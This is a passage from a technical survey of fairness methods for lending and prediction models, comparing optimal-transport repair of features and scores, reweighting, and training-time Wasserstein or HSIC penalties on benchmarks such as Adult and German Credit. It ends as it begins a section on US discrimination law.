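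The method also requires values that can be ranked, so Feldman and colleagues removed unordered categories from the data before testing it. On Adult, full repair by sex lowered the balanced accuracy of a support vector machine (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with customers split at age 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Repairing Adult for sex and race together reduced accuracy about as much as whichever separate repair reduced it more. Feldman and colleagues think this worked partly because each combination of sex and race still contained enough people.

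### Whole records

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, treat all of a person's numerical features as a single point and move both groups' points onto their W2 barycentre. In the example with income and savings, one optimal transport plan pairs (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 1) with (1, 0). If the groups are equally large, both members of a pair move to their midpoint, which is (0, 0.5) or (1, 0.5). The joint distribution is then the same in both groups, so any model that uses only the repaired features satisfies strong demographic parity.

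The plan minimizes squared distance, which depends on the features' units. If income is in dollars and employment in years, income accounts for almost all of the distance, so the features first need comparable scales.

Another difficulty is that when groups differ in size, one person may have several partners. Suppose group a has one person with a value of 5, group b has two people with 3 and 9, and both groups count equally. The midpoints are 4 and 7. If we give the person in group a their average, 5.5, the groups still differ. del Barrio and colleagues instead split that person into two half-weight copies, one at 4 and one at 7. This achieves exact parity in the sample, but a lender who must make a single decision about an applicant has to choose a copy at random.

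They also bound the accuracy lost. Let K be the fastest rate at which the probability of repayment changes as a person's features change. The error rate of the best classifier on repaired data exceeds that of the best classifier on the original data and the group by at most

2√2 × K × √(p_a p_b) × W2(features in group a, features in group b)

where p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the population. The idea is that moving a record changes the best decision only if the probability of repayment crosses one half on the way. The resulting loss is then at most twice the change in that probability, which is at most K times the distance moved. The barycentre is the target that minimizes this bound, which is the authors' reason for choosing it. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025), which extends the method, repeats this justification.

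But the proof has a gap. It compares the best original classifier with one that uses both the repaired features and the group, while parity requires a classifier that doesn't use the group. Suppose two equally large groups have identical features, but 90% of one group repays and 10% of the other, regardless of features. The repair changes no records, so the bound is zero. Yet the best classifier's error rises from 10% to 50% when it can't use the group. The bound holds if the features predict repayment in the same way in both groups.

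Del Barrio and colleagues trained two classifiers on five numerical features from the Adult dataset and then repaired 2,500 test records. They measured the ratio of women's rate of positive predictions to men's.

| Classifier | Repair of the test records | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 20.6% | 0.50 |
| | each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 |
| | whole records, averaged | 21.8% | 0.94 |
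| | whole records, split | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | none | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| | each feature separately | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| | whole records, averaged | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| | whole records, split | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The ratio of 1.00 was certain in advance because splitting makes the two groups of test records identical, so it is not evidence about people outside the sample. The confidence intervals for separate repair also include 1, so this experiment does not show that the dependence left by separate repair did any harm on Adult. The errors are more informative. Splitting barely raised the logistic regression's error but raised the random forest's by nearly 4 points, although a forest retrained on repaired data might have done better.

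### Partial and random repair

Full repair can reduce accuracy too much, as it does on German Credit. Feldman and colleagues therefore also propose geometric repair, which moves every value only a fraction λ of the way to its repaired position. The Wasserstein distance between the groups then shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size.

del Barrio and colleagues object that the groups can remain perfectly distinguishable. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 2 and 3 in one group and between −3 and −2 in the other. After 80% of the repair, the ranges are 0 to 1 and −1 to 0. They still don't overlap, so an adversary can identify everyone's group and a model can approve one group and reject the other.

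Their alternative, random repair, moves each person all the way to the common target with probability λ and otherwise leaves them where they are. Each group's new distribution is then λ times the common target plus 1 − λ times its original distribution. The common part cancels when we subtract one group's distribution from the other's, so for any fixed model that doesn't use the group, the parity gap at every threshold is 1 − λ times the gap on the original data. In the example, 80% random repair limits every such model's gap to 20 points.

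On Adult, del Barrio and colleagues looked for the smallest λ that brought the ratio's confidence interval up to 0.8. With the random forest, that λ was 0.5 for both methods, with an error of 19.3% for random repair and 20.8% for geometric repair. With logistic regression, they report a λ of 0.3 for random repair and 0.55 for geometric repair. The 0.3 is hard to explain, because a 30% random repair leaves 70% of the gap and so would raise a ratio of 0.50 only to about 0.65 if men's rate stayed the same.

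Randomness also has a practical drawback. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out that a rejected loan applicant could apply again and get a different result. A lender can prevent this by storing the first draw, but it still has to tell the applicant that the decision was partly random.

### Reweighting

FairWASP, a method that Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how much each record counts but not the record itself. It chooses weights that make the recorded outcomes nearly independent of the group while keeping the weighted dataset as close as possible to the original in Wasserstein distance. The best weights are whole numbers, so the method in effect deletes some records and duplicates others. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women in the data repaid. We can replace ten men who repaid with copies of similar men who defaulted, and ten women who defaulted with copies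 of similar women who repaid. Both groups then have a repayment rate of 70%. Any training algorithm can use the resulting data, and the model does not need a person's group as an input when it makes decisions. But the groups' features still differ, so a model trained on these data can still give the two groups different score distributions.

### The quantile map

The map onto the W2 barycentre described earlier can also repair finished scores. This quantile map replaces each person's score with the weighted average of the groups' scores at that person's rank within their own group. For the six applicants in the training example, if the two groups have equal weight, each new score is the simple average of the two groups' scores at that rank.

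| Rank in own group | Score in group a | Score in group b | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| middle | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| highest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.65, the lender used to approve one applicant from group a and two from group b. It now approves one from each, and the two groups' approval rates also match at every other threshold.

With unequal weights, the smaller group moves further. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) describes the map in terms of salaries. Suppose 20% of employees belong to a minority, and that at some rank the market pays a minority employee $40,000 and a majority employee $50,000. The repaired salary for both is 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = $48,000. The paper's formula for the extra pay per pair of one minority and one majority employee gives $6,000 here. The total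 wage bill stays the same, though, because there are four majority employees for each minority employee, so each raise of $8,000 is offset by four cuts of $2,000.

### The least cost of strong demographic parity

Two groups of researchers proved independently in 2020 that no other method of achieving strong demographic parity has a lower squared error. They were Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. Let f* be the best possible prediction of the outcome Y from a person's features and group, meaning the average of Y among people who share both. Let μ_g be the distribution of f* in group g, and p_g the group's share of the population. Then

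lowest extra squared error under strong demographic parity = Σ p_g W2²(μ_g, barycentre)

and the quantile map applied to f* attains it.

The proof has three steps. Let h be any prediction that satisfies strong demographic parity, and let ν be its distribution, which is the same in every group.

1. Among people with the same features and group, the errors Y − f* average zero. The mean squared error of h is therefore that of f* plus the mean of (f* − h)². This second term is the cost of fairness.
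2. Within group g, pairing each person's f* with their h gives a transport plan from μ_g to ν. Its cost cannot be lower than W2²(μ_g, ν). The cost of fairness is thus at least Σ p_g W2²(μ_g, ν), and by definition the barycentre is the ν that makes this sum smallest.
3. The quantile map moves every group onto the barycentre while keeping people in order, which is the cheapest transport between distributions on a line. Its cost therefore equals the lower bound.

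For two groups, the sum simplifies to p_a p_b W2²(μ_a, μ_b). The six applicants have a W2² of 0.02, so parity requires a mean squared change in the scores of ¼ × 0.02 = 0.005. In the table, the scores in each group move by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, which gives the same mean square.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Squared error measures accuracy. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good predicted probabilities are. Le Gouic and colleagues note that the result does not give the lowest rate of wrong decisions after a threshold.
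- The starting scores are the best possible predictions f*. Applied to an ordinary model's scores, the map still makes the smallest mean squared change that produces parity, but a different fair model could be more accurate.
- The map can use the person's group.
- The scores in each group have a density, so no score is shared by a positive proportion of people.

Ties, which tree models often produce, violate the last assumption. In the earlier example, one group has four people at 0.4 and one at 0.9, and everyone in the other group scores 0.5. With equal weights, the barycentre has 80% of people at 0.45 and 20% at 0.70. The people at 0.5 all have the same score, so the fifth of them who get 0.70 must be chosen at random. Le Gouic and colleagues show that such a randomized map is still optimal. Chzhen and colleagues get the same effect by adding a tiny random number to every score before ranking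 it.

Chzhen and colleagues estimate the map from a sample with known groups but no outcomes. They use half of the sample to compute ranks and the other half to look up the scores at those ranks. Whatever model produced the scores, the largest parity gap at any threshold is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of sampled people in the smaller group. With 10,000 people in that group, the bound is about 6 percentage points. Lowering it to 1 point would take about 360,000.

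### Regression experiments

Chzhen and colleagues tested the map on five regression tasks with several kinds of base model, averaging the results over 30 random splits of the data. The table gives their results for random forests. The gap is the largest parity gap at any threshold, in points. NLSY is a US survey that has followed young people into adulthood.

| Data and outcome | Groups | Squared error, before / after | Largest gap, before / after |
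|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, crime rate | share of Black residents | 0.020 / 0.033 | 45 / 8 |
| US law students, grades | race | 0.046 / 0.064 | 11 / 2 |
| NLSY, grades | race | 0.055 / 0.070 | 55 / 3 |
| Portuguese schools, final grade | gender | 3.59 / 4.18 | 45 / 2 |
| One university, first-semester grades | gender | 1.31 / 1.49 | 10 / 1 |

The gaps nearly vanished, but squared error rose by between 14% and 65%. The theorem helps explain the largest increase. The two groups of communities are almost equal in size, and their mean crime rates are 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in means alone adds ¼ × 0.22² = 0.012 to the increase in squared error that parity requires, close to the observed increase of 0.013. A better algorithm could have avoided very little of this increase, because any fair prediction has to ignore the difference in means.

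The law school result fits less well. The groups' predictions were already within 11 points of each other at every threshold, so parity should have raised the error only slightly, yet the error rose by 39%. Estimating the map from a limited sample may account for part of this. The way Chzhen and colleagues chose model settings may also have contributed, since they first shortlisted the settings with nearly the lowest error and then picked the one with the smallest gap.

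On all five tasks, a training-time method by Agarwal and colleagues had lower error than the quantile map but larger gaps. On the crime data, its error was 0.029 and its gap was 13 points.

### Stopping short of full parity

Partial repair is more attractive for scores than its results on features suggest. If we move every score a fraction λ of the way to its repaired value, the difference between the groups at each rank shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size, and so do W1 and W2. Each score moves λ times as far as in full repair, so if the starting scores are f*, the extra squared error is λ² times that of full repair. Halving the average parity gap then adds a quarter as much squared error as removing it.

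Random repair reduces W1 by the same factor but produces λ times the distortion of full repair, because a share λ of people make the full move. However, it has an advantage at the worst threshold. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.3 and everyone in an equally large group scores 0.7.

| Repair | Scores, first group | Scores, second group | W1 | Largest parity gap | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
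| None | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 100 points | 0 |
| Partial, λ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 points | 0.01 |
| Random, λ = 0.5 | half 0.3, half 0.5 | half 0.5, half 0.7 | 0.2 | 50 points | 0.02 |
| Full | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 points | 0.04 |

An insurer that turns scores into prices would probably prefer partial repair, which narrows the gap for everyone with less distortion. A lender that uses a single threshold has more reason to consider random repair.

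Partial repair moves all ranks by the same fraction. In October 2026, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, worked out when this is the best way to stop short. They let the user set a tolerance ε for the Wasserstein distance between groups and look for the most accurate predictions within it. Their solution for two groups and squared error starts from the groups' quantile functions. At each rank u, let m(u) be the weighted average of the two groups' scores and Δ(u) the difference between them. The extra squared error then splits into

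mean of (change in m)² + p_a p_b × mean of (change in Δ)²

Changing m increases the error without bringing the groups closer, so the best solution leaves m unchanged. The remaining task is to find which differences within the tolerance are closest to the original ones. The answer depends on which distance the tolerance limits.

- A limit on W2 multiplies every difference by the same factor. This is shrinkage, and it coincides with partial repair.
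- A limit on W1 subtracts the same amount from the size of every difference and sets those that are smaller than this amount to zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- A limit on the maximum distance, W∞, cuts every difference larger than ε down to ε and leaves the others unchanged. This is clipping.

The next table applies the three rules to the six applicants. The two groups' scores differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 at the three ranks, so W1 is 0.133, W2 is 0.141 and W∞ is 0.2. Each tolerance is half the original distance.

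| Limit | Differences | Scores in group a | Scores in group b | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.800 | 0.300, 0.700, 0.900 | 0 |
| W1 ≤ 0.067 | 0.033, 0.133, 0.033 | 0.233, 0.533, 0.833 | 0.267, 0.667, 0.867 | 0.0011 |
| W2 ≤ 0.071 | 0.050, 0.100, 0.050 | 0.225, 0.550, 0.825 | 0.275, 0.650, 0.875 | 0.0013 |
| W∞ ≤ 0.1 | 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.200, 0.550, 0.800 | 0.300, 0.650, 0.900 | 0.0008 |
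| Exact parity | 0, 0, 0 | 0.250, 0.600, 0.850 | 0.250, 0.600, 0.850 | 0.0050 |

The three limits are not equally strict, so we can't rank the rules by the last column, and the pattern of differences is more informative. If we tighten the W1 limit to 0.033, soft-thresholding removes the differences at the lowest and highest ranks but leaves a difference of 0.1 in the middle. A limit on the average parity gap therefore allows a large difference for a few people. Clipping instead changes only the ranks where the groups are furthest apart. But a small W∞, like a small W1, can still leave a large parity gap at some threshold.

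Wang and colleagues first tried the rules on simulated data. With 2,000 people, setting the W2 tolerance at half the original distance removed almost half of the gap on new data. It increased the error about a quarter as much as full repair did, as the λ² rule predicts.

They then predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 Californian adults, grouped as white and non-white. The uncorrected model explained 58.2% of the variance. Full repair removed more than 90% of the Wasserstein distance on new data and lowered the variance explained to 57.4%. A tolerance of about half the original distance recovered 61% of that loss, whereas the λ² rule predicts 73%. Part of the shortfall comes from converting scores to estimated ranks and back, which lowers accuracy slightly even when the tolerance is so loose that the scores hardly need to change.

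With three or more groups, the simple formulas no longer apply in general, so Wang and colleagues compute the solution numerically. They repeated the income analysis for white, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, but the largest distance on new data was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. An audit that compared each minority only with the white majority would have missed this gap. In a simulation with groups of 20%, 30% and 50%, the smallest group's scores moved almost three times as far as the largest group's, because the loss weights every person equally and moving a smaller group the same distance adds less to it.

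### When each repair needs a person's group

| Method | Needed to build the repair | Needed for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of features, separately or as whole records | features and group | group, before scoring |
| FairWASP | features, group and outcome | nothing |
| Quantile map, full or partial | scores and group | group, after scoring |

If a lender repairs its training data but gives the model new applicants' raw features, it loses the guarantee of parity, because those features still have different distributions in the two groups. The lender therefore has to repair new applicants' features too, and even random repair uses each applicant's group to compute the repaired values.

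All these methods except FairWASP use the protected attribute in handling each individual case, which the law may not allow. With data repair, however, a data provider can repair the records itself and pass them on to its customers without that attribute.

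## How training-time penalties and repair compare

Penalties and repair can both give groups nearly the same distribution of scores. To choose between them, a lender needs to know which keeps more accuracy at the same level of disparity. Published comparisons conflict, largely because the models compared often differ in more than the fairness method.

### What a fair comparison needs

The quantile map uses each applicant's group, so it should be compared with a penalized model that also has the group as a feature. A penalized model without that feature is at a disadvantage, and any difference in accuracy may come from the missing information.

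Penalties and repairs should also be compared on the same base model. Suppose boosted trees with a penalty have an error of 17%, and a repaired logistic regression has an error of 19%. If their errors before correction were 14% and 17%, the penalty added three points and the repair only two. Data preparation also affects the comparison. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) collected the accuracies reported in earlier fairness papers and found that they differed by up to 17 percentage points on Adult and 9 on German Credit.

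One error rate and one disparity value per method are rarely enough for a comparison. For example, a model with 15% error and a gap of 4 points is neither better nor worse than one with 16% error and no gap. We need a curve for each method that shows its error at every level of disparity. Producing these curves takes a lot of computation. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of 10 methods on 6 tabular datasets, notes that filling in its tables completely requires trying many fairness strengths.

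Every comparison should also include a constant model, which gives everyone the same answer and so has no gap. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) discarded any penalized network that kept less than a quarter of the ordinary network's accuracy advantage over the constant model. If the constant model is right 50% of the time and the ordinary network 80%, the cut-off is 57.5% accuracy.

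### The Wasserstein penalty against score repair

Jiang and colleagues compared their W1 penalty with a score repair that maps every group onto the W1 barycentre. Both methods started from the same logistic regression. The table shows four of their measures on test data. The average error is taken over 100 evenly spaced thresholds. The gap at 0.5 sums the absolute differences between each group's approval rate and the overall rate, and the pairwise disparity sums the W1 distances between all pairs of groups.

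| Dataset | Method | Error at 0.5 | Average error | Gap at 0.5 | Pairwise disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 14.2% | 19.8% | 0.413 | 0.806 |
| | penalty | 19.9% | 20.8% | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| | penalty, group not a feature | 23.0% | 23.3% | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| | score repair | 17.4% | 21.4% | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| German Credit | none | 24.8% | 31.9% | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| | penalty | 30.6% | 31.1% | 0.000 | 0.003 |
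| | penalty, group not a feature | 30.6% | 30.9% | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| | score repair | 25.8% | 32.7% | 0.068 | 0.023 |
| Bank Marketing | none | 9.4% | 13.8% | 0.135 | 0.610 |
| | penalty | 11.4% | 15.1% | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| | penalty, group not a feature | 11.4% | 13.1% | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| | score repair | 10.0% | 14.4% | 0.016 | 0.062 |
| Communities and Crime | none | 11.6% | 19.5% | 0.581 | 7.649 |
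| | penalty | 31.3% | 31.5% | 0.000 | 0.039 |
| | penalty, group not a feature | 31.3% | 31.5% | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| | score repair | 32.1% | 36.3% | 0.226 | 0.680 |

Pairwise disparity sums the gaps between every pair of groups, so it grows with the number of groups. Adult has four groups here, which form six pairs, and its average parity gap per pair falls from 13.4 points to 0.7 with either the penalty or score repair. Communities and Crime has eight groups, which form 28 pairs, and its average gap falls from 27.3 points to 0.1 with the penalty and 2.4 with score repair.

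On Adult, the two methods have nearly the same disparity, and the penalty has a slightly lower average error. At a threshold of 0.5, however, score repair has an error rate 2.5 points lower, with practically the same gap. A lender that uses that threshold would do better with score repair.

Score repair did much worse on Communities and Crime, possibly because the groups overlap. Jiang and colleagues split the communities at the median share of residents for each of four categories (Black, white, Asian and Hispanic), which gives eight groups. Each community therefore seems to belong to four groups, but the repair is derived for disjoint groups.

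Jiang and colleagues also tested separate thresholds for each group, which should have produced parity at 0.5. On Adult, the gap at 0.5 was still 0.327, too large to be explained by chance in a test set of 16,281 people. The baseline evidently did not work as intended, so its poor results are weak evidence against group thresholds.

### Checking for constant models

On three of the four datasets, the penalized models look very much like constant models. This is an inference from the published tables, because Jiang and colleagues do not report approval rates.

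German Credit is the clearest case. About 30% of its customers are bad risks, so approving everyone gives an error of about 30%. The penalized model has an error of 30.6% and no gap at a threshold of 0.5. The version without the group has the same error and gap, as does another baseline that constrains approval rates at many thresholds. The simplest explanation is that all three models approved everyone in the test set, where 101 of the 330 customers were bad risks.

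About 11.5% of cases in Bank Marketing are positive, according to the class ratio in *FFB*. Both penalized models have an error of 11.4% and a gap of 0.001 on this dataset. In Communities and Crime, about 30% of communities are positive by construction, and both penalized models have an error of 31.3% and no measurable gap.

The average errors also suggest that the penalized model scores nearly every community in Communities and Crime close to 0. Its error is 31.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 31.5% averaged over all thresholds. These figures would usually differ more if the scores were spread out. When nearly all scores are close to 0, almost any threshold labels those communities negative, so the error stays at the share of positives.

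Average error is therefore a poor measure for comparing these methods. A model that gives every German customer a score of 1 would have an average error of about 30.6%, lower than the uncorrected regression's 31.9%, even though it does not distinguish between customers at all. So the penalty's lower average error on Communities and Crime (31.5% against 36.3% for repair) does not show that it predicts better.

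A model could in principle reach the same error and gap with a mixture of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, but doing so on three datasets would be a remarkable coincidence. Jiang and colleagues recognized that strict constraints led to "degenerate classifiers" in one of their baselines, so they loosened the constraints there.

Jiang and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest disparity, which favours constant models, so these results don't show that a Wasserstein penalty must produce one. Score repair kept most of the regression's advantage over the constant model on German Credit and Bank Marketing, but left more disparity. On Communities and Crime, score repair failed the check because it made more errors than the constant model and left a substantial gap. The penalized model is clearly better than a constant one only on Adult, and only when it can use group membership.

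### Which penalty to compare

The Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) compares training-time methods with one another. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, using 14,428 GPU hours, on tabular data, images and online comments. They tested two adversarial methods and penalties on group means, on the mutual information between predictions and the group, and on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Their measures of disparity included the parity gap and the area between the cumulative curves, which is W1.

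HSIC gave the best overall balance between accuracy and fairness, especially on tabular data, though it did less well on images. It measures the dependence between the score and the group. For two groups with population shares p_a and p_b, it reduces to the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier:

HSIC = 2 p_a² p_b² × MMD²

This holds if the kernel for the group is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. With a suitable kernel for the scores, HSIC compares whole distributions, so its success supports the case against matching means. If one group makes up 2% of the data, the factor in front of MMD² is about 160 times smaller than with equal groups, so the penalty needs a correspondingly larger weight.

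Increasing the penalty weight reliably reduced disparity with most methods, but adversarial debiasing was hard to control. On tabular and image data, fairness fluctuated much more during training than accuracy did. Han and colleagues got stable results by gradually reducing the size of the training steps and stopping once they were very small.

Han and colleagues also trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset with different splits and random seeds. On German Credit, the parity gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. On Bank Marketing, the gap between age groups averaged 10.9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A method could appear to halve either gap by luck, and they recommend neither dataset for fairness tests. The gap between men and women on Adult varied far less, averaging 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7.

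FFB covers neither repair methods nor the Wasserstein penalty. Its results give a good reason to prefer distributional penalties to mean penalties, but they cannot show whether a lender should train with a penalty at all.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt compared training-time methods and data repair with the simplest form of score repair, which sets a separate threshold for each group. They used equalized odds as the fairness criterion and trained 11,000 models in 11 test settings, using the five ACS tasks and a survey of medical spending. In the main experiments, they grouped people by race as white, Black, Asian or other.

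The comparison was designed to avoid two errors in earlier work. Researchers had compared methods with different base models, and had compared exact repair with methods that only approximately satisfied equalized odds.

Their remedy for the first error is "unprocessing". Suppose an ordinary model A has an accuracy of 82% and a 30-point gap in error rates, while a fairness-trained model B has an accuracy of 79% and a 5-point gap. We cannot tell which is better, because A is more accurate but B has the smaller gap. Unprocessing sets a new threshold on B's scores for each group, chosen only to maximize accuracy. If this raises B's accuracy to only 80.5%, A's scores are the better starting point. We would then expect A to match or beat B once we also reduce A's gap to 5 points.

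To correct the second error, they allow score repair to leave a gap between groups. The user sets a tolerance r, and neither the true positive rates nor the false positive rates of any two groups may differ by more than r. Each threshold gives a group one pair of rates, and choosing randomly between two thresholds gives pairs in between. A linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, then selects one pair per group to minimize the overall loss within the tolerance.

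Strict equalized odds (r = 0) requires every group to have the same true positive and false positive rates. The classifier must then give up accuracy on groups whose scores are more informative, often by making some decisions at random. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, letting the rates differ by up to 5 points makes randomization unnecessary.

For each ACS task, they trained 1,000 models, combining four kinds of base model with five fairness methods or none, with 50 random settings for each combination. They then picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, regardless of fairness, and repaired it at tolerances 0.01 apart. On test data, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals.

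The best of the other methods were FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to boosted trees, and exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains a series of reweighted models. The second took about ten times as long to fit as ordinary boosted trees. Data repair did worse. One method that learns a fair representation could reach low disparity, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

On three of the five tasks, a fairness method produced the model with the best underlying scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may benefit from using more computation. Adjusting the thresholds afterwards still gave the best trade-off, so a developer could treat fairness training as one more way to find accurate scores.

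### Why repair does so well, and where it may not

This result has a theoretical explanation. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, group thresholds are close to optimal for equalized odds. Boosted trees probably come close to this on large tables. Lohaus and colleagues credit Lipton and colleagues with a similar result for demographic parity at one threshold, which is that the most accurate classifier within any limit on the parity gap uses a separate threshold for each group.

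For regression, *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that a repair-based algorithm is minimax optimal, so no method has a better worst-case error rate as the sample grows. The paper concludes that practitioners can focus on improving ordinary regression and adapt the result afterwards.

Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds for yes-or-no decisions, not equal score distributions, and they used only tabular data. None of the competing methods they tested used a Wasserstein penalty. Neural networks for images or text may be much further from the best possible predictions, and thresholds on a trained model's scores are far from optimal in some known counterexamples.

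Shilova and colleagues compared a Wasserstein penalty with the quantile map, using boosted trees for both. Only the quantile map used the group membership of new people. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for the income tasks (higher is better) and the mean absolute error for the crime task (lower is better).

| Task | Penalty: area or error | Penalty: gap | Quantile map: area or error | Quantile map: gap |
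|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 75.6 | 1.4 points | 74.3 | 0.0 points |
| Income, by ethnicity | 76.3 | 4.2 points | 74.6 | 7.8 points |
| Crime rate | 13.3 | 9.7 points | 14.0 | 5.9 points |

For ethnicity, the penalty did better than repair on both measures even though it used less information. The other two rows are inconclusive because the penalty gave better predictions but left a larger gap. They resemble the mismatch that Cruz and Hardt warn about, since they compare an approximate penalty with an exact repair. A partial repair of the scores would have made the comparison fairer.

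The quantile map's task was also harder, because it equalizes approval rates at every threshold, while the table measures income gaps at only one. If a lender will never change its threshold, using a separate threshold for each group can close the gap there without changing the ranking within any group or merging the groups' scores.

In this study, the quantile-map repair and the training-time penalty each took about four minutes on the million-row FairJob dataset, compared with 12 seconds for uncorrected boosted trees. The quantile map may be faster in other software, since it needs little more than sorting.

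Medina-Olivares and colleagues object that a repair made at one threshold may not hold when a lender changes the threshold. This is a good argument against group thresholds, but it does not apply to the quantile map.

### Newer comparisons

For equalized odds on tabular data, the experiments by Cruz and Hardt contradict the common belief that training-time methods achieve the best trade-off between utility and fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still says that these methods typically do, because they optimize both together.

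*Where to Intervene?* (2026) also found modest gains from training-time methods. Its classifiers learned from synthetic tables, generated with noise to protect the privacy of people in the original data. Training-time methods largely preserved accuracy but corrected less bias than data repair or score repair. Among them, only exponentiated gradient reduction consistently improved fairness. The paper calls training-time methods insufficient when a large correction is needed. Its results may not hold for ordinary data, because the noise could affect some methods more than others.

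*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested a combination of the two approaches on ACSIncome and on ENEM, a dataset about a Brazilian school-leaving exam. Models were trained with a fairness method until disparity fell below a chosen limit, and their outputs were then repaired. Performance usually fell between that of the two methods alone, with only slight improvements in some cases. Training also took more computation than repair. A lender that already has a good repair therefore has little reason to add a penalty, at least for these tasks.

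### Working without the group at decision time

The best argument for a penalty is that it needs group labels only during training. A lender may have these labels for past customers who answered a survey but not for new applicants. Even where the lender could ask applicants for their group, they may refuse to answer or give false answers.

Some score repair methods also work without the group membership of new cases. Most of the existing methods listed in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) need it, but one by Xian and Zhao has a version that does not. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) presents another such method, ESVDFair, which modifies a trained network, and compares it with the quantile map of Chzhen and colleagues on data about law students.

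| Method | Squared error | Largest parity gap at any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 37.6 points |
| Quantile map, uses the group | 0.061 | 26.7 points |
| ESVDFair, does not use the group | 0.088 | 23.5 points |

The trade-offs appear to differ, although the paper describes them as similar. ESVDFair reduced the gap by 3 points more than the quantile map but added more than five times as much squared error, and the 3-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The paper reports that, on a second dataset, ESVDFair had lower error and disparity than the other repairs.

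Penalized models can also lose accuracy when they do not use group membership as an input, as Jiang and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset show. If the remaining features identify the group poorly, the correction changes many scores that did not need changing.

If the inputs identify the group well, the model can infer the group from them. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained image networks on CelebA with a penalty on the difference between the groups' mean outputs. The networks took only photographs as input. For each of 72 pairs of target and protected attribute, they trained networks with 12 different penalty weights. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to recover the protected attribute from its last layer.

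In 71 of the 72 cases, the attribute tended to become easier to recover as the penalty grew, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called a person attractive, the penalty made the outputs more equal by making the network more sensitive to sex, and the classifier's accuracy in recovering sex rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that does this openly. It has two outputs: f(x) predicts the target and g(x) predicts the group, with values close to 0 for one group and 1 for the other. After training, they combine them into one score:

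F(x) = f(x) + c₁ g(x) + c₂

The constant c₁ shifts the scores of people the network assigns to one group, which has the same effect as giving that group its own threshold. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same last layer, so the combined network has the same structure as an ordinary one.

With suitable constants, F matched the penalized networks' decisions about as closely as retrained copies of those networks with a new random seed did. Lohaus and colleagues could therefore use F to test how decisions would change if the network assigned each person to the other group. They replaced each person's g(x) with the other group's median value. For the fairest networks in the attractiveness task, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with only about 7% when the networks were retrained with another seed.

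The evidence was weaker on the smile-prediction task. There the penalty reduced the parity gap only from about 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, and Lohaus and colleagues could not tell whether the network treated the groups differently.

The two-output network was also easier to control. The goal was to reduce the original gap by 80% on each of eight target attributes, with sex as the protected attribute. The two-output network met this goal for all eight, with accuracy close to that of thresholds based on the true group, while the penalty met it for only one. The network also needs only one training run, whereas the penalty needs a new run for each penalty weight.

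These experiments used photographs, which reveal a person's sex far more clearly than a loan application usually does. They tested mean penalties and a method that changes training labels, but not Wasserstein penalties. A Wasserstein penalty also rewards a network for recognizing groups, because shifting one group's scores is often the easiest way to match the distributions. If adversarial training on the last layer succeeds, it should prevent the network from recognizing groups at that layer, and Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their results to apply to this method.

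With a training-time penalty, the application form does not have to ask for a person's group, which is a practical advantage. But the penalty does not ensure that the model treats people the same way regardless of their group.

### The law on using group data

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which is when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more. Correcting disparate impact can itself amount to disparate treatment.

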